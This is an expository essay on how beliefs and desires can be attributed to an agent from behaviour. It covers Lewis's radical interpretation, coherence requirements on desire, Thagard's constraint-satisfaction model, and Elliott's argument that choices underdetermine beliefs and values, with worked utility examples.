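# Attributing desires and other mental states: what coherence requires beyond logical consistency

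## Attributing beliefs and desires, and how little logical consistency rules out

People often say what others believe or want, for example that a neighbour wants the hedge cut or that a child thinks the shop is shut. An attribution is a claim that a particular agent has a particular belief, desire or other mental state. Observers can't see these states, so they have only behavioural evidence, meaning what the agent does, says and is disposed to do, described without assuming anything about its mental states. Philosophers, decision theorists and computer scientists have tried to say what makes one attribution right and another wrong when both fit what the agent does.

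Logical consistency is an obvious first test for an attribution of beliefs and desires, but a weak one. A set of contents is logically consistent when all of them could be true together. Almost any behaviour is compatible with almost any desire if the interpreter adjusts the agent's beliefs to match, and the adjusted beliefs rarely contradict anything. Most proposals therefore require some further fit among an agent's attitudes. "Coherence" is the general word for whatever fit a proposal requires, and logical consistency is only one part of it.

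Many philosophers still discuss the problem in the form the American philosopher David Lewis gave it. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined a man, Karl, about whom we start out knowing every physical fact and nothing else. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his whole physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. From this we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Beliefs and desires come in degrees and change over time, so a full answer would give, for each moment, how strongly Karl believes and wants each thing.

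In this set-up, no evidence about Karl's behaviour or brain is missing. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how a real investigator might proceed. His answer was that Karl's attitudes must conform, more or less, to the common-sense theory of persons, which he divided into six principles. One of them, charity, favours attributions that make Karl reasonable. Another, the Rationalization Principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up at noon, he should have beliefs and desires according to which that is a good thing. Behaviour here means raw bodily movement. The path of Karl's fingers is part of the data, but saying that he is signing a cheque is already partly an interpretation, since signing involves an intention.

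### The basic terms

To believe something is to take it to be the case. A person can believe that a coffee mug is on the desk, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), without thinking about the mug. Desire is harder to define. If Nora desires tea, in the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), she will typically make some, take pleasure in the idea of it, and find her thoughts returning to it. The most widely held theory treats the first of these effects as essential, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories treat pleasure, attention or an appearance of goodness as essential instead.

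That definition of desire refers to belief, and belief depends on desire in turn. Someone who believes that it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and does not want to get wet. Neither state produces distinctive behaviour by itself, because behaviour always reflects some combination of the two.

A preference is a comparative attitude. An agent prefers one option to another, on the rough definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, when the first is more desirable or choice-worthy for that agent. Nora may want both tea and coffee, and prefer tea. A degree of belief is a measure of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so that someone who looks at the clouds and thinks rain slightly more likely than not might have a degree of belief of 0.6 that it will rain. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent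 wants an outcome: if Nora's utility for tea is 8 and her utility for coffee is 6, she wants the tea more. Expected utility brings degrees of belief and utilities together. It is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if she takes that option:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who has a 0.6 degree of belief in rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The table gives two sets of utilities she might have.

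| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of getting wet | 0 | 2 |
| Utility of staying dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of staying dry with hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4 | (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4 |

Both sets rank the three outcomes in the same order, but she should take the umbrella on the first and leave it on the second. An interpreter who knows only the order of someone's wants therefore cannot yet say what that person has reason to do. The interpreter also needs to know the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities. The choice of zero point and unit makes no difference, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which options have higher expected utility.

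### A man with an umbrella

Suppose a man walks down the street on a dry day with an umbrella under his arm. Perhaps he expects rain and wants to stay dry. Perhaps he expects no rain and wants to return the umbrella to a friend. He may want to look respectable and think an umbrella helps. Or he may be a gardener who longs for rain and has a superstition that carrying an umbrella brings it on. The first and last explanations give him opposite desires about the weather, but both fit the same behavior. In each of the four explanations, the belief and the desire are logically consistent with each other.

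An interpreter can make sense of any act in terms of any desire by attributing to the agent the belief that the act will satisfy the desire. This belief may be false or bizarre, but a bizarre belief is rarely self-contradictory, and the interpreter can change any other attributed beliefs that would conflict with it.

Degrees of belief and desire allow even more combinations to fit the same action. If the man has the first set of utilities from the table but a degree of belief in rain of only 0.1, leaving the umbrella at home looks much better than taking it. Taking it comes out ahead again if he minds getting wet much more than the walker did, with a utility below −40. So a man who is fairly sure of rain and mildly dislikes getting wet, and a man who thinks rain unlikely but dreads getting wet, both carry umbrellas, and there is a continuous range of other combinations between them.

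Further observation helps. If the man hands the umbrella to someone at the corner and walks on without it, the story about the friend becomes much more plausible. But handing it over is another act that many different beliefs and desires could explain. Asking him doesn't settle the matter either, because people also have reasons for what they say. A man embarrassed by his superstition might well say that he expects rain. Most people would dismiss the gardener story without asking, and they would probably be right to. They would dismiss it because few people hold such a belief and nothing in the man's experience supports it, not because it is logically inconsistent.

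An interpreter who requires logical consistency may not say that the man believes both that the day will stay dry and that it will rain at four. This restricts which beliefs the interpreter can attribute to him, but whether there is a similar restriction on desires is a separate question.

### Conflicting beliefs and conflicting desires

A belief is supposed to match the world, so a person who believes something false has made a mistake, but a person whose desire goes unsatisfied has not. If two beliefs cannot both be true, we therefore know that at least one is mistaken before we look at the world. Conflict between two desires guarantees only that at least one will go unsatisfied, which is a disappointment but not an error.

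In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato argues that the soul has parts. On Alasdair MacIntyre's reading, the argument assumes that a man cannot desire to do something and desire not to do it at the same time. Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, quote MacIntyre's objection that the man cannot satisfy both desires but can still have both. If MacIntyre is right, a conflict of desires alone gives no reason to divide the person into parts.

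In *On essentially conflicting desires*, Patricia Marino argues that desires are inconsistent when the agent could not fulfil them all, whatever their logical form. A girl who wants to be the tallest in her family and also wants her brother to be the tallest has inconsistent desires, although neither is the negation of the other. Marino resists the idea that we must either redescribe such desires to remove the conflict or condemn them. If a man wants his sister to know about her husband's affair and also wants her not to know, for example, an interpreter might say that he really wants the honesty that would come with her knowing and the peace that would come with her not knowing, which are not contradictory aims. Marino also claims that essential conflicts are common and no worse for the agent than conflicts due to circumstance. This is plausible at least from the agent's side. Someone invited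 to two weddings on the same afternoon has to miss one, and it is little comfort to her that she could have attended both if they had been on different days.

Verdejo (2020) dissents in *Norms for pure desire*, proposing principles of coherent desire modelled on those for belief, including a principle of consistency, which the paper defends against objections. Even if some such norm holds, people can violate it, so an interpreter needs a further argument before using it to reject an attribution. The man with the sister may still want both things, even if the norm forbids it.

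### Coherence as a standard and as a constraint

That last point depends on a distinction between two uses of coherence. Suppose a woman says she expects rain and hates getting wet, but walks out without the umbrella by her door. We can use coherence as a standard, assuming she has these attitudes and criticizing her for leaving the umbrella behind. We can also use it as a constraint on attribution, and treat her conduct as a reason to doubt that she has those attitudes. Perhaps she did not really expect rain, or minds getting wet less than she says.

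The two uses are in tension. If the constraint were absolute, nobody could fall short of the standard, because an interpreter would have to explain every apparent lapse by attributing different beliefs and desires. Lewis avoided this by requiring only approximate conformity, so Karl can lapse occasionally and still have beliefs. But Lewis made it a precondition of the Rationalization Principle that the attributed beliefs and desires be coherent enough for us to compare the expected utilities of Karl's possible actions. He also held that a set of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires only if it roughly conforms to the common-sense theory, so a creature that no such set fitted would have no beliefs or desires to criticise.

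Expected utility theory mispredicts many real choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This does not settle whether people ought to follow the theory, but it can count heavily against using it as a constraint on which beliefs and desires to attribute to them. If Karl does not maximise expected utility, an interpreter who assumes that he does will keep inventing desires and beliefs to explain what were only mistakes.

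### Missing evidence and missing facts

Suppose the man with the umbrella dies that evening, before anyone has spoken to him. The explanation that he expected rain and the explanation that he had an errand may fit the evidence equally well. This is underdetermination, and most people would say that one of the explanations was true and that we will never learn which. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact about which of the competing attributions is right.

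The distinction comes from a dispute about translation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, one of whom says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The translations "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit equally well with every occasion on which the speaker assents to or dissents from the word. Quine concluded that nothing makes either translation the correct one. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines theories in physics too, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is different, because the choice of translation remains open even after we settle on a physical theory and thereby settle all the facts there are.

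The reply depends on two premises: that physical facts determine whatever facts there are, and that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are dispositions to verbal behaviour. Lewis accepted a version of the first, holding that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or desire. Karl's attitudes are therefore indeterminate wherever the physical facts don't determine them. Lewis did not accept the second premise, since his data include everything inside Karl's skull. But his six principles directly use only Karl's behaviour, his dispositions, and his history of evidence and training.

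Lewis conceded some indeterminacy. When no attribution satisfies all the constraints perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he offered the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. But he would not accept two perfect solutions that gave Karl different beliefs or desires. He wrote that a proof that the known constraints allowed this would also prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. *The nature of representation* (2015), an Imperfect Cognitions interview, describes the same reaction to "crazy interpretations". One's first instinct is to look for the missing constraint, and the alternative is to accept that mental content is less determinate than it seemed. Lewis called his position a credo, which is fair, because no counterexample could refute a position that treats every counterexample as a reason to keep searching.

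Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, was less troubled by indeterminacy. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by the word and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson compared such alternatives to Fahrenheit and centigrade, two ways of recording the same facts. The comparison is imperfect here, because the choice between these interpretations determines whether the speaker's sentence is true, while converting a temperature never makes a true reading false.

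### What interpretation is for

Davidson could be calm partly because of his view of what a belief is. He and Daniel Dennett are the best-known interpretationists, who hold that having a mental state consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne states the view more cautiously: we can know a priori that someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. On the rival view, interpretation only discovers states that exist independently of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, for example, take beliefs to be relations to structured representations in the mind. The two camps disagree about a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves in every way like a normal human being, but we know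 almost nothing about what goes on in his head. An interpretationist would say we already know enough to conclude that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A defender of inner representations would call that a good guess that examining his head could overturn.

The Stanford entry groups Lewis with the interpretationists, but Byrne says he is certainly not one, because the all-knowing interpreter in the story of Karl is a dramatic device, and the physical facts and the constraints alone determine what Karl believes and desires. J. Robert G. Williams has since developed Lewis's approach into a theory that Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, summarises without mentioning an interpreter: the correct beliefs and desires to attribute to an agent are those that best rationalise her, given her perceptual evidence and her dispositions to act. On such a theory, coherence is part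 of what makes an attribution true. If inner representations instead have their content independently of coherence, coherence is only a clue to that content, and the most coherent account of the man with the umbrella could be wrong.

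## Coherence requirements on desires held at the same time

A woman intends to tell her friend some bad news, believes that she can do it only by phoning today, and has no intention of phoning. Her attitudes are logically consistent, since she could tell her friend and phoning could be the only way to do it. Many philosophers would still call her structurally irrational. Structural rationality concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever the merits of each, while substantive rationality concerns responding well to reasons and evidence. A structural requirement forbids a combination of attitudes, or having some attitudes while lacking others. The woman can meet the requirement she violates either by deciding to phone or by dropping her plan to tell her friend.

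### Attitudes that do not survive full view

Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* gives a general definition of incoherence, whereas philosophers usually list candidate requirements and test them against intuition. On this definition, a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if part of what it is to have them is to be disposed to give up at least one under "full transparency". Under full transparency, the agent knows and consciously believes that she has all the attitudes, without self-deception or mental division. She need not believe that they break a rule. One person's inability to sustain a combination of attitudes does not show that the combination is incoherent, because the disposition must come from the nature of the attitudes.

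The phone call is based on an example of Worsnip's, which has two versions. In the first, the woman dreads the conversation and never thinks about her intention and her belief together. She really has both, and is incoherent. In the second, she announces that she absolutely intends to tell her friend, that phoning today is the only way, and that she has no intention of phoning. This sounds like a joke. Worsnip concludes that she doesn't genuinely intend to tell her friend, though she may wish to, or think it would be good if she did.

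An interpreter who seems to have found an incoherent combination can either find something that keeps the agent from seeing her attitudes together or withdraw one of the attributions. Worsnip thinks we rely on the assumption of coherence all the time. If we know that Tim intends to drink a beer and we see him heading for the fridge, we conclude that he believes there is beer in it. If we didn't assume that his attitudes cohere, we would have no more reason to attribute that belief than the belief that the only beer is in the garage. We needn't assume that Tim is being sensible, since the inference holds even if he is due at a child support hearing. But it works only because we already know what Tim intends; otherwise, he could be going to the fridge for milk.

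Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, object that the definition is circular. People who notice a clash between their attitudes see that they must give something up and reason about what, rather than simply finding that one attitude has disappeared. Presumably they see that their attitudes are incoherent, which is what the disposition was supposed to explain. In a 2021 book, Worsnip claimed only that the disposition can serve as a test for incoherence. That is a significantly weaker claim for a theory of what coherence is, but a test is enough for an interpreter.

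On Fullhart and Martinez's own account, attitudes are coherent when there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied and the agent's psychology is still as described. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention is satisfied when the agent carries it out. Suppose the woman believes that she won't tell her friend unless she now intends to phone. In any world where this belief is true and she does tell her friend, she intends to phone, so the description of her as lacking that intention is false there.

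### Active and dormant attitudes

Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, makes the bolder claim that beliefs and intentions always meet the coherence requirements while they are active. An attitude is active when the agent is using it in reasoning or action, whether or not she is conscious of it. Lee imagines a man who says that he intends to visit a friend at three, that getting a taxi now is the only way to do so, and that he doesn't intend to get one. His listeners can't make sense of this unless he takes something back. If he says only that he wants to visit his friend but doesn't want to spend money on a taxi, they can understand him.

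Dormant attitudes can conflict. Lee borrows a case from the philosopher John Broome in which someone has recently moved the whisky from under the bed to behind the fridge. When he acts on instinct he heads for the bedroom, but when he thinks first he goes to the kitchen. He has two contradictory beliefs about where the whisky is, and different circumstances activate them. Lee argues that this doesn't make him irrational, because irrationality is something we can hold against a person. If someone plans an omelette at midnight and then spends the morning racing to meet a deadline, we can't fairly blame her for never intending to break eggs. Lee concludes that coherence requirements apply to people only while all the relevant attitudes are active, and that people always meet the requirements when they apply.

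If Lee is right, these requirements only constrain attribution and give us no grounds for criticising anyone. An interpreter may not attribute a clash among active beliefs and intentions, even as a lapse. But the interpreter now needs to know which attitudes are active, and this creates a new way to save a bad attribution. Whenever the man's behaviour conflicts with a belief we have attributed to him, we can call that belief dormant. In the whisky case this is reasonable, because we can say what activates each belief and check. Without an account of when an attitude becomes active, the constraint rules out very few attributions.

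### Principles for desire alone

Neither Worsnip's test nor Lee's thesis places a means-end requirement on desire. Lee's explanation is that belief settles what is true and intention settles what to do, and wanting something settles neither. Verdejo, by contrast, holds desires to three principles:

- **Consistency:** a person ought not to want p and also want not-p.
- **Modus ponens:** a person who wants p, and wants it to be the case that if p then q, ought to want q.
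- **Conjunction:** a person ought to want p and want q if and only if she wants p and q together.

Each principle applies only to desires a person holds at the same time, and only when she has their contents clearly in mind and cares about them. If she violates one, she is less than fully rational in that respect, though she may still be rational overall. Verdejo argues for such principles on the grounds that having an attitude towards something requires grasping what follows from it. If someone claims to want the wall to be green but not to want it to have a colour, we suspect that she hasn't understood her own words.

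Most of the objections Verdejo answers are cases in which apparently reasonable people have conflicting desires. In Michael Bratman's example, someone wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a chapter today, but knows there isn't time for both. Verdejo replies that these desires are not inconsistent, because they conflict only when combined with a further belief. In John Williams's example, Casanova wants a kiss and also wants to be refused it, because the chase adds to the pleasure. Verdejo answers that Casanova wants the refusal now and the kiss later. Bernard Williams pointed out that one object can have attractive and unattractive features. Verdejo replies that someone who wants the scent of a rose without its thorns has two desires about two different things. These replies seem right, but they also show how rarely the consistency principle applies.

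Neil Sinhababu sees nothing wrong with wanting both to stay single and to marry George Clooney. Patricia Marino describes someone who wants a friend to win a competition, out of affection, but also wants her not to win, because he is competing too. Verdejo accepts that the desires in these harder cases may conflict but denies that they are beyond criticism. The answer "yes and no" would not satisfy Clooney if he proposed, or the friend if she asked, "Do you want me to win?"

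This reply isn't convincing. A proposal calls for a decision, and "yes and no" is a bad answer because it doesn't give one. The friend would probably understand if he told her that he'd love her to win and would also love to win himself. His two desires also pass Worsnip's test, since he can keep both in mind indefinitely without losing either. Bernard Williams observed that discovering a conflict doesn't weaken desires the way it weakens beliefs, and that a desire we decide against may return as regret. Verdejo treats this as a fact about how conflict feels, but it also matters for interpretation. If conflicting desires can persist when the person is aware of the conflict, finding one is no reason to think that we have misread them.

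### Wanting two things and wanting both

The conjunction principle is easier to test. Verdejo defends it with the example of a person who wants a gin and tonic but turns down a glass of gin and a glass of tonic. On this view, she is refusing gin alone and tonic alone, but she still wants both gin and tonic, in the same glass.

The converse is less plausible. Suppose a woman with a headache has two painkillers. Either one would cure her, but taking both would make her very ill. Her utility is 0 for taking neither, 8 for taking just one and −50 for taking both. Her degree of belief that she will take the second pill is 0.1, whether or not she takes the first.

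Expected utility of taking the first pill: (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × −50) = 2.2

Expected utility of not taking it: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 8) = 0.8

She prefers taking the first pill to not taking it. If her degree of belief that she will take the first is also 0.1, then by the same calculation she also prefers taking the second to not taking it. Taking both is the worst outcome. So if wanting something means preferring it to its absence, she wants to take the first pill, wants to take the second and wants not to take both. Verdejo counts this as an apparent breach of the conjunction principle, but all of these preferences follow from a single set of utilities and degrees of belief.

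A defender of the principle could say that, like the gin drinker, she wants each pill only on its own. That would save the principle, but if interpreters may redescribe desires whenever they violate it, they will never have to give up an attribution because of it. Wanting p and wanting q does not commit a person to wanting both. Intentions are different. As Bratman noted, the man can want to play basketball and want to finish his chapter without being at fault, but he is at fault if he plans to do both while knowing that he can't.

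### Desires that count without settling

Philosophers call a desire *pro tanto* when it counts in favour of an act without settling whether to do it. An overall preference is the one a person has after weighing everything. Much of the disagreement about conflicting desires comes from confusing the two. Someone at a party may want to leave because she has to be up early and want to stay because she is having fun. This seems to be a problem for Fullhart and Martinez, since she can't both stay and leave in any world. One of their solutions is to treat leaving and staying as means to more general ends, being rested and having fun, which she can achieve together in some worlds. Another is to say that a desire is satisfied when its object really is desirable. Leaving can be desirable for the sleep and staying for the fun, but they can't both be the most desirable overall.

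The second solution also works for Marino's example of a man competing against a friend. Her winning would be good because it would make her happy, and bad because he would lose. He is ambivalent, but he is incoherent only if he prefers, overall, both that she win and that she lose. Worsnip treats circular preferences similarly. On his view, if a person sees that their preferences form a circle and feels no pressure to break it, those preferences were only pro tanto desires.

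Weakness of will is a harder case, because it seems to involve an overall judgement that doesn't settle what the person intends. She may think she ought to apologise, be fully aware that she thinks so, and still not intend to. Worsnip admits that people can knowingly be in this state and concludes that incoherence comes in degrees. People are disposed to bring their intentions into line with their judgements, but other things can block that disposition. Fullhart and Martinez suspect that weakness of will isn't incoherent at all, since the person's belief that she ought to apologise could be true even if she never does.

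Donald Davidson explained in 1970 how someone can act against an overall judgement without contradicting it. In his example, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He weighs his health against his comfort and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. On Davidson's analysis, the man's overall judgement is the conditional one that staying in bed is better given all these reasons, while the judgement that goes with his action is the unconditional one that getting up is better. These are compatible, just as "given the barometer, rain is likely" is compatible with "it won't rain". The man's mistake is failing to act on the judgement that his reasons, taken together, support.

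His getting up is therefore evidence only of the unconditional judgement. To attribute the overall judgement, we need other evidence, such as what he said beforehand or his annoyance afterwards. Otherwise an interpreter could attribute any overall judgement to anyone and explain contrary behaviour as weakness. Worsnip's version similarly allows us to attribute open defiance of one's own judgement only if there are enough other signs of that judgement.

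### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

All these requirements forbid particular small combinations of attitudes, but they don't help an interpreter choose among the many sets that contain none of those combinations. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, model coherence as a quantity. Their model has a set of elements, which may be beliefs, goals or actions, and weighted links between pairs of them. Positive links join elements that fit together, and negative links join elements that conflict. The problem is to split the elements into accepted and rejected. A split satisfies a positive link when it puts both elements on the same side, and a negative link when it puts them on opposite sides. The most coherent split is the one with the greatest W, the total weight of the links it satisfies.

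Thagard and Millgram (1997), in *Inference to the best plan*, apply the idea to decisions. An action has a positive link to any goal it helps to achieve, and actions or goals that are hard to combine have negative links. To separate wanted from unwanted, they also add a special element that is always active, with a positive link to each goal the person wants for its own sake. Without this element, accepting every rejected element and rejecting every accepted one would satisfy the same links, so W would be the same for a plan and its opposite.

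Suppose a researcher has a job offer in another city. The elements are taking the job, staying, doing better research, earning more and her family's comfort. She wants to do better research and wants her family to be comfortable, both for their own sake. Here are the results for three of the possible splits of these elements, using invented weights.

| Link | Weight | Take the job, keep all three goals | Stay, keep only comfort | Stay, keep comfort and research |
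|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and staying (negative) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Job and research | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Job and salary | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staying and comfort | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Salary and comfort | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Research for its own sake | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Comfort for its own sake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (W)** | **21** | **18** | **17** | **16** |

Taking the job and keeping all three goals is the best of the 32 possible splits. Accepting both actions or rejecting both loses the 5 points on the negative link, so those splits can score at most 16. If she became more convinced that staying would make her family comfortable, and the weight of that link rose from 3 to 5, staying and keeping only comfort would score highest, 19 to 18.

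In that case she would give up research as a goal as well as the job, because rejecting both satisfies the link between them. Thagard and Millgram regard this revision of goals as an advantage over theories in which people only choose means to fixed ends. Their example is a runner who likes to run every day and adopts the goal of a marathon to suit the habit. But people who turn down a job often still want what it offered. So "rejected" can reasonably mean that a goal has dropped out of someone's plans, but not that she no longer desires it. The model seems better suited to intentions and overall preferences than to pro tanto desires.

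The best split also quickly becomes hard to find as the number of elements grows. With 100 elements there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ splits, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. They found a method guaranteed to reach about 88 per cent of the best possible weight. They also describe a cruder method that places the elements one at a time, each on whichever side satisfies more weight so far, and never moves them afterwards. They suggest that this method may partly describe how people with limited attention think.

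In the example, the cruder method gives different answers depending on where the researcher starts. If she considers research, the job, the salary, staying and comfort, in that order, she takes the job, with a total of 18. If she considers comfort, staying, the job, research and the salary, in that order, she stays, with a total of 17. Her weights are the same both times. An interpreter who saw her decide differently on two days might wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind about what mattered.

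### Where the weights come from

The answers depend on the weights, and there is no agreed way to find them. In Thagard and Millgram's main example, a decision theorist named Howard has an offer from Harvard. They gave him three intrinsic goals (scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own), set nearly all the weights to 1, and found that he should move. When they added his and his family's comfort as intrinsic goals, they found that he should stay. They argue that the pattern of links matters more than the exact numbers, but an interpreter doesn't know which goals are linked to the special element. They suggest biological needs, indoctrination and comparison with others as sources of intrinsic goals, and concede that they haven't said enough about how goal structures arise.

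Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives one possible source for the weights on intrinsic goals. On this view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it fully and vividly, and the stronger the pleasure, the stronger the desire. The weights would then have a meaning apart from the choices they are supposed to explain. Fehige acknowledges that the measure needs correcting for drugs, bad moods and habit, since someone who has lived for years in a cosy flat may feel nothing at the thought of it. The measure would not supply the other weights, because how far a job helps research is a matter of belief.

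An interpreter who knows only the researcher's choice can fit very different weights to it. Suppose she takes the job. She would have done so whether the weight on her family's comfort for its own sake was 0 or 300, because the best plan that includes the job and the best plan that includes staying both keep that goal once its weight is more than 1. In this network, her choice is therefore no evidence of how much she cares about their comfort, and it doesn't show that she put her career before her family.

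## How far choices fix beliefs and desires

One choice told us little about how much the researcher cared about her family's comfort. An interpreter who had watched her for years and knew what she would have done in circumstances that never arose could judge this much better. Lewis argued in 1983 that even this interpreter could not work out her beliefs and desires from her choices and sensory evidence. Several theorems in decision theory seem to prove the opposite.

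### Worlds that evidence and action cannot separate

Lewis only sketched the argument. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, fills in the details for an imaginary, perfectly typical Karl, using four main assumptions:

- **Beliefs:** Karl's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. He spreads a total of 1 over the possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. His degree of belief in a proposition is the total for the worlds where it is true.
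- **Values:** each world has an intrinsic value for Karl that doesn't depend on his beliefs and never changes.
- **Learning:** when Karl gets new evidence, he rules out the worlds that conflict with it and scales up the rest in proportion, so that they total 1 again.
- **Choice:** Karl takes the option he desires most. The strength of his desire for an option is the average value of the worlds where he takes it, weighted by how likely he thinks each of them is if he does.

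Suppose there are three worlds in which Karl has exactly the same experiences and makes exactly the same movements all his life. To illustrate Elliott's numbers, suppose also that these worlds differ only in what happens to Karl's town after his death. The two attributions below agree about every other world.

| What happens to the town | Belief, first attribution | Value, first attribution | Belief, second attribution | Value, second attribution |
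|---|---|---|---|---|
| It floods | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| It slowly empties | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| It prospers | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On the first attribution, Karl thinks prosperity is the likeliest of the three and wants it most. On the second, he is certain that it won't happen and wants it least. But the three worlds have a total probability of 0.6 on both attributions, and the same average value:

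First: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7

Second: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7

Karl takes the same option in all three worlds. Suppose he plants a tree in these worlds, and also in others with a total probability of 0.2 and an average value of 3. On both attributions, the strength of his desire to plant it is (0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.8 = 6. Each of his other options also has the same strength of desire on both attributions, so they predict the same choices.

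New evidence doesn't help, because Karl has the same experiences in all three worlds. If he learns something that rules out other worlds with a total probability of 0.2, his degrees of belief in the three worlds become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 on the first attribution, and 0.375, 0.375 and 0 on the second. The average value is still 7 on both attributions. Asking Karl about the town wouldn't help either, since his answer is one more piece of behaviour, and he gives the same answer in all three worlds.

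A man's choice to give money for flood defences fits with his wanting his town to prosper, but it also fits with other beliefs and desires. An interpreter can rearrange his beliefs and values among the worlds where he gives, and separately among those where he doesn't, without changing how attractive giving is to him, as long as each group of indistinguishable worlds keeps its total probability and average value. Lewis concluded that an interpreter must also treat some beliefs and desires as more eligible for attribution than others.

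The assumption that Karl's values never change is the least realistic of the four, but the argument needs it. Elliott imagines that Karl grows to care more about someone as long as he is confident that the two of them have a loving relationship. Two attributions that differ on how confident he is would then predict different values later, and eventually different choices. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to remove most of the underdetermination, and random changes would add to it.

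An interpreter might also look for separate physical states underlying Karl's beliefs and his values, and ask what would happen if they were combined differently. The first set of beliefs with the second set of values gives an average of 6, and the second set of beliefs with the first set of values gives 4.5, so in principle the combinations could lead to different choices. But this test can't rule out a third attribution, on which Karl expects the flood and longs for it, with beliefs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3. This is the first attribution with flood and prosperity exchanged, so every combination has an exact counterpart.

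### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem starts from an agent's preferences and derives beliefs and utilities that would account for them. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) describes a typical theorem as showing that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, there is exactly one set of degrees of belief, and one set of utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One constraint is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water. Others are more technical. Frank Ramsey's theorem of this kind appeared in 1931, after his death, and Leonard Savage published another in 1954.

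Savage treats an act as an assignment of consequences to states of the world, such as rain and dry weather. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how this lets us compare degrees of belief. We can offer the walker with the umbrella a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. If she prefers the first gamble, she thinks rain more likely than not. We can then compare rain with the results of coin tosses, and with enough tosses we can narrow her degree of belief to as small a range around 0.6 as we like. We can work out her utilities from similar choices. If she is indifferent between carrying an umbrella in dry weather and an even chance of getting wet or staying dry with her hands free, then the utility of carrying it in dry weather is halfway between the utilities of those two outcomes.

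So choices alone seem to fix both beliefs and desires, while Lewis held that choices and evidence together don't. Lewis must have known Ramsey's and Savage's theorems but didn't discuss them in his argument. One common explanation is that he was assuming Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which preferences don't fix beliefs uniquely. But Elliott points out that the same kind of argument works in Savage's framework and in Lewis's own causal decision theory. Another explanation is that Savage's theorem needs an implausibly large stock of acts. Elliott argues that even an unlimited stock wouldn't help.

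### Other options and other evidence

Elliott's own explanation is that the theorems and Lewis use different facts about choice. A theorem like Savage's needs a complete ranking of options, but an actual choice reveals at most which available option the agent ranks first. To get the rest of the ranking, decision theorists ask what the agent would choose if she had different options. Lewis's interpreter instead knows how Karl would behave if he had different evidence.

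Facts of the second kind can't replace facts of the first. Suppose Karl ranks tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above water, and he makes tea. To find out how he ranks coffee and juice, the interpreter needs a case in which Karl learns only that he will have one of those two, but no sensory experience is so limited. If Karl finds the tea tin empty, he may also learn that his guest got up early, and want coffee for the sake of company. Giving Karl more options makes the problem worse. If he could make any proposition true, he would always bring about the best world compatible with his evidence, and we would never see how he ranked less specific propositions.

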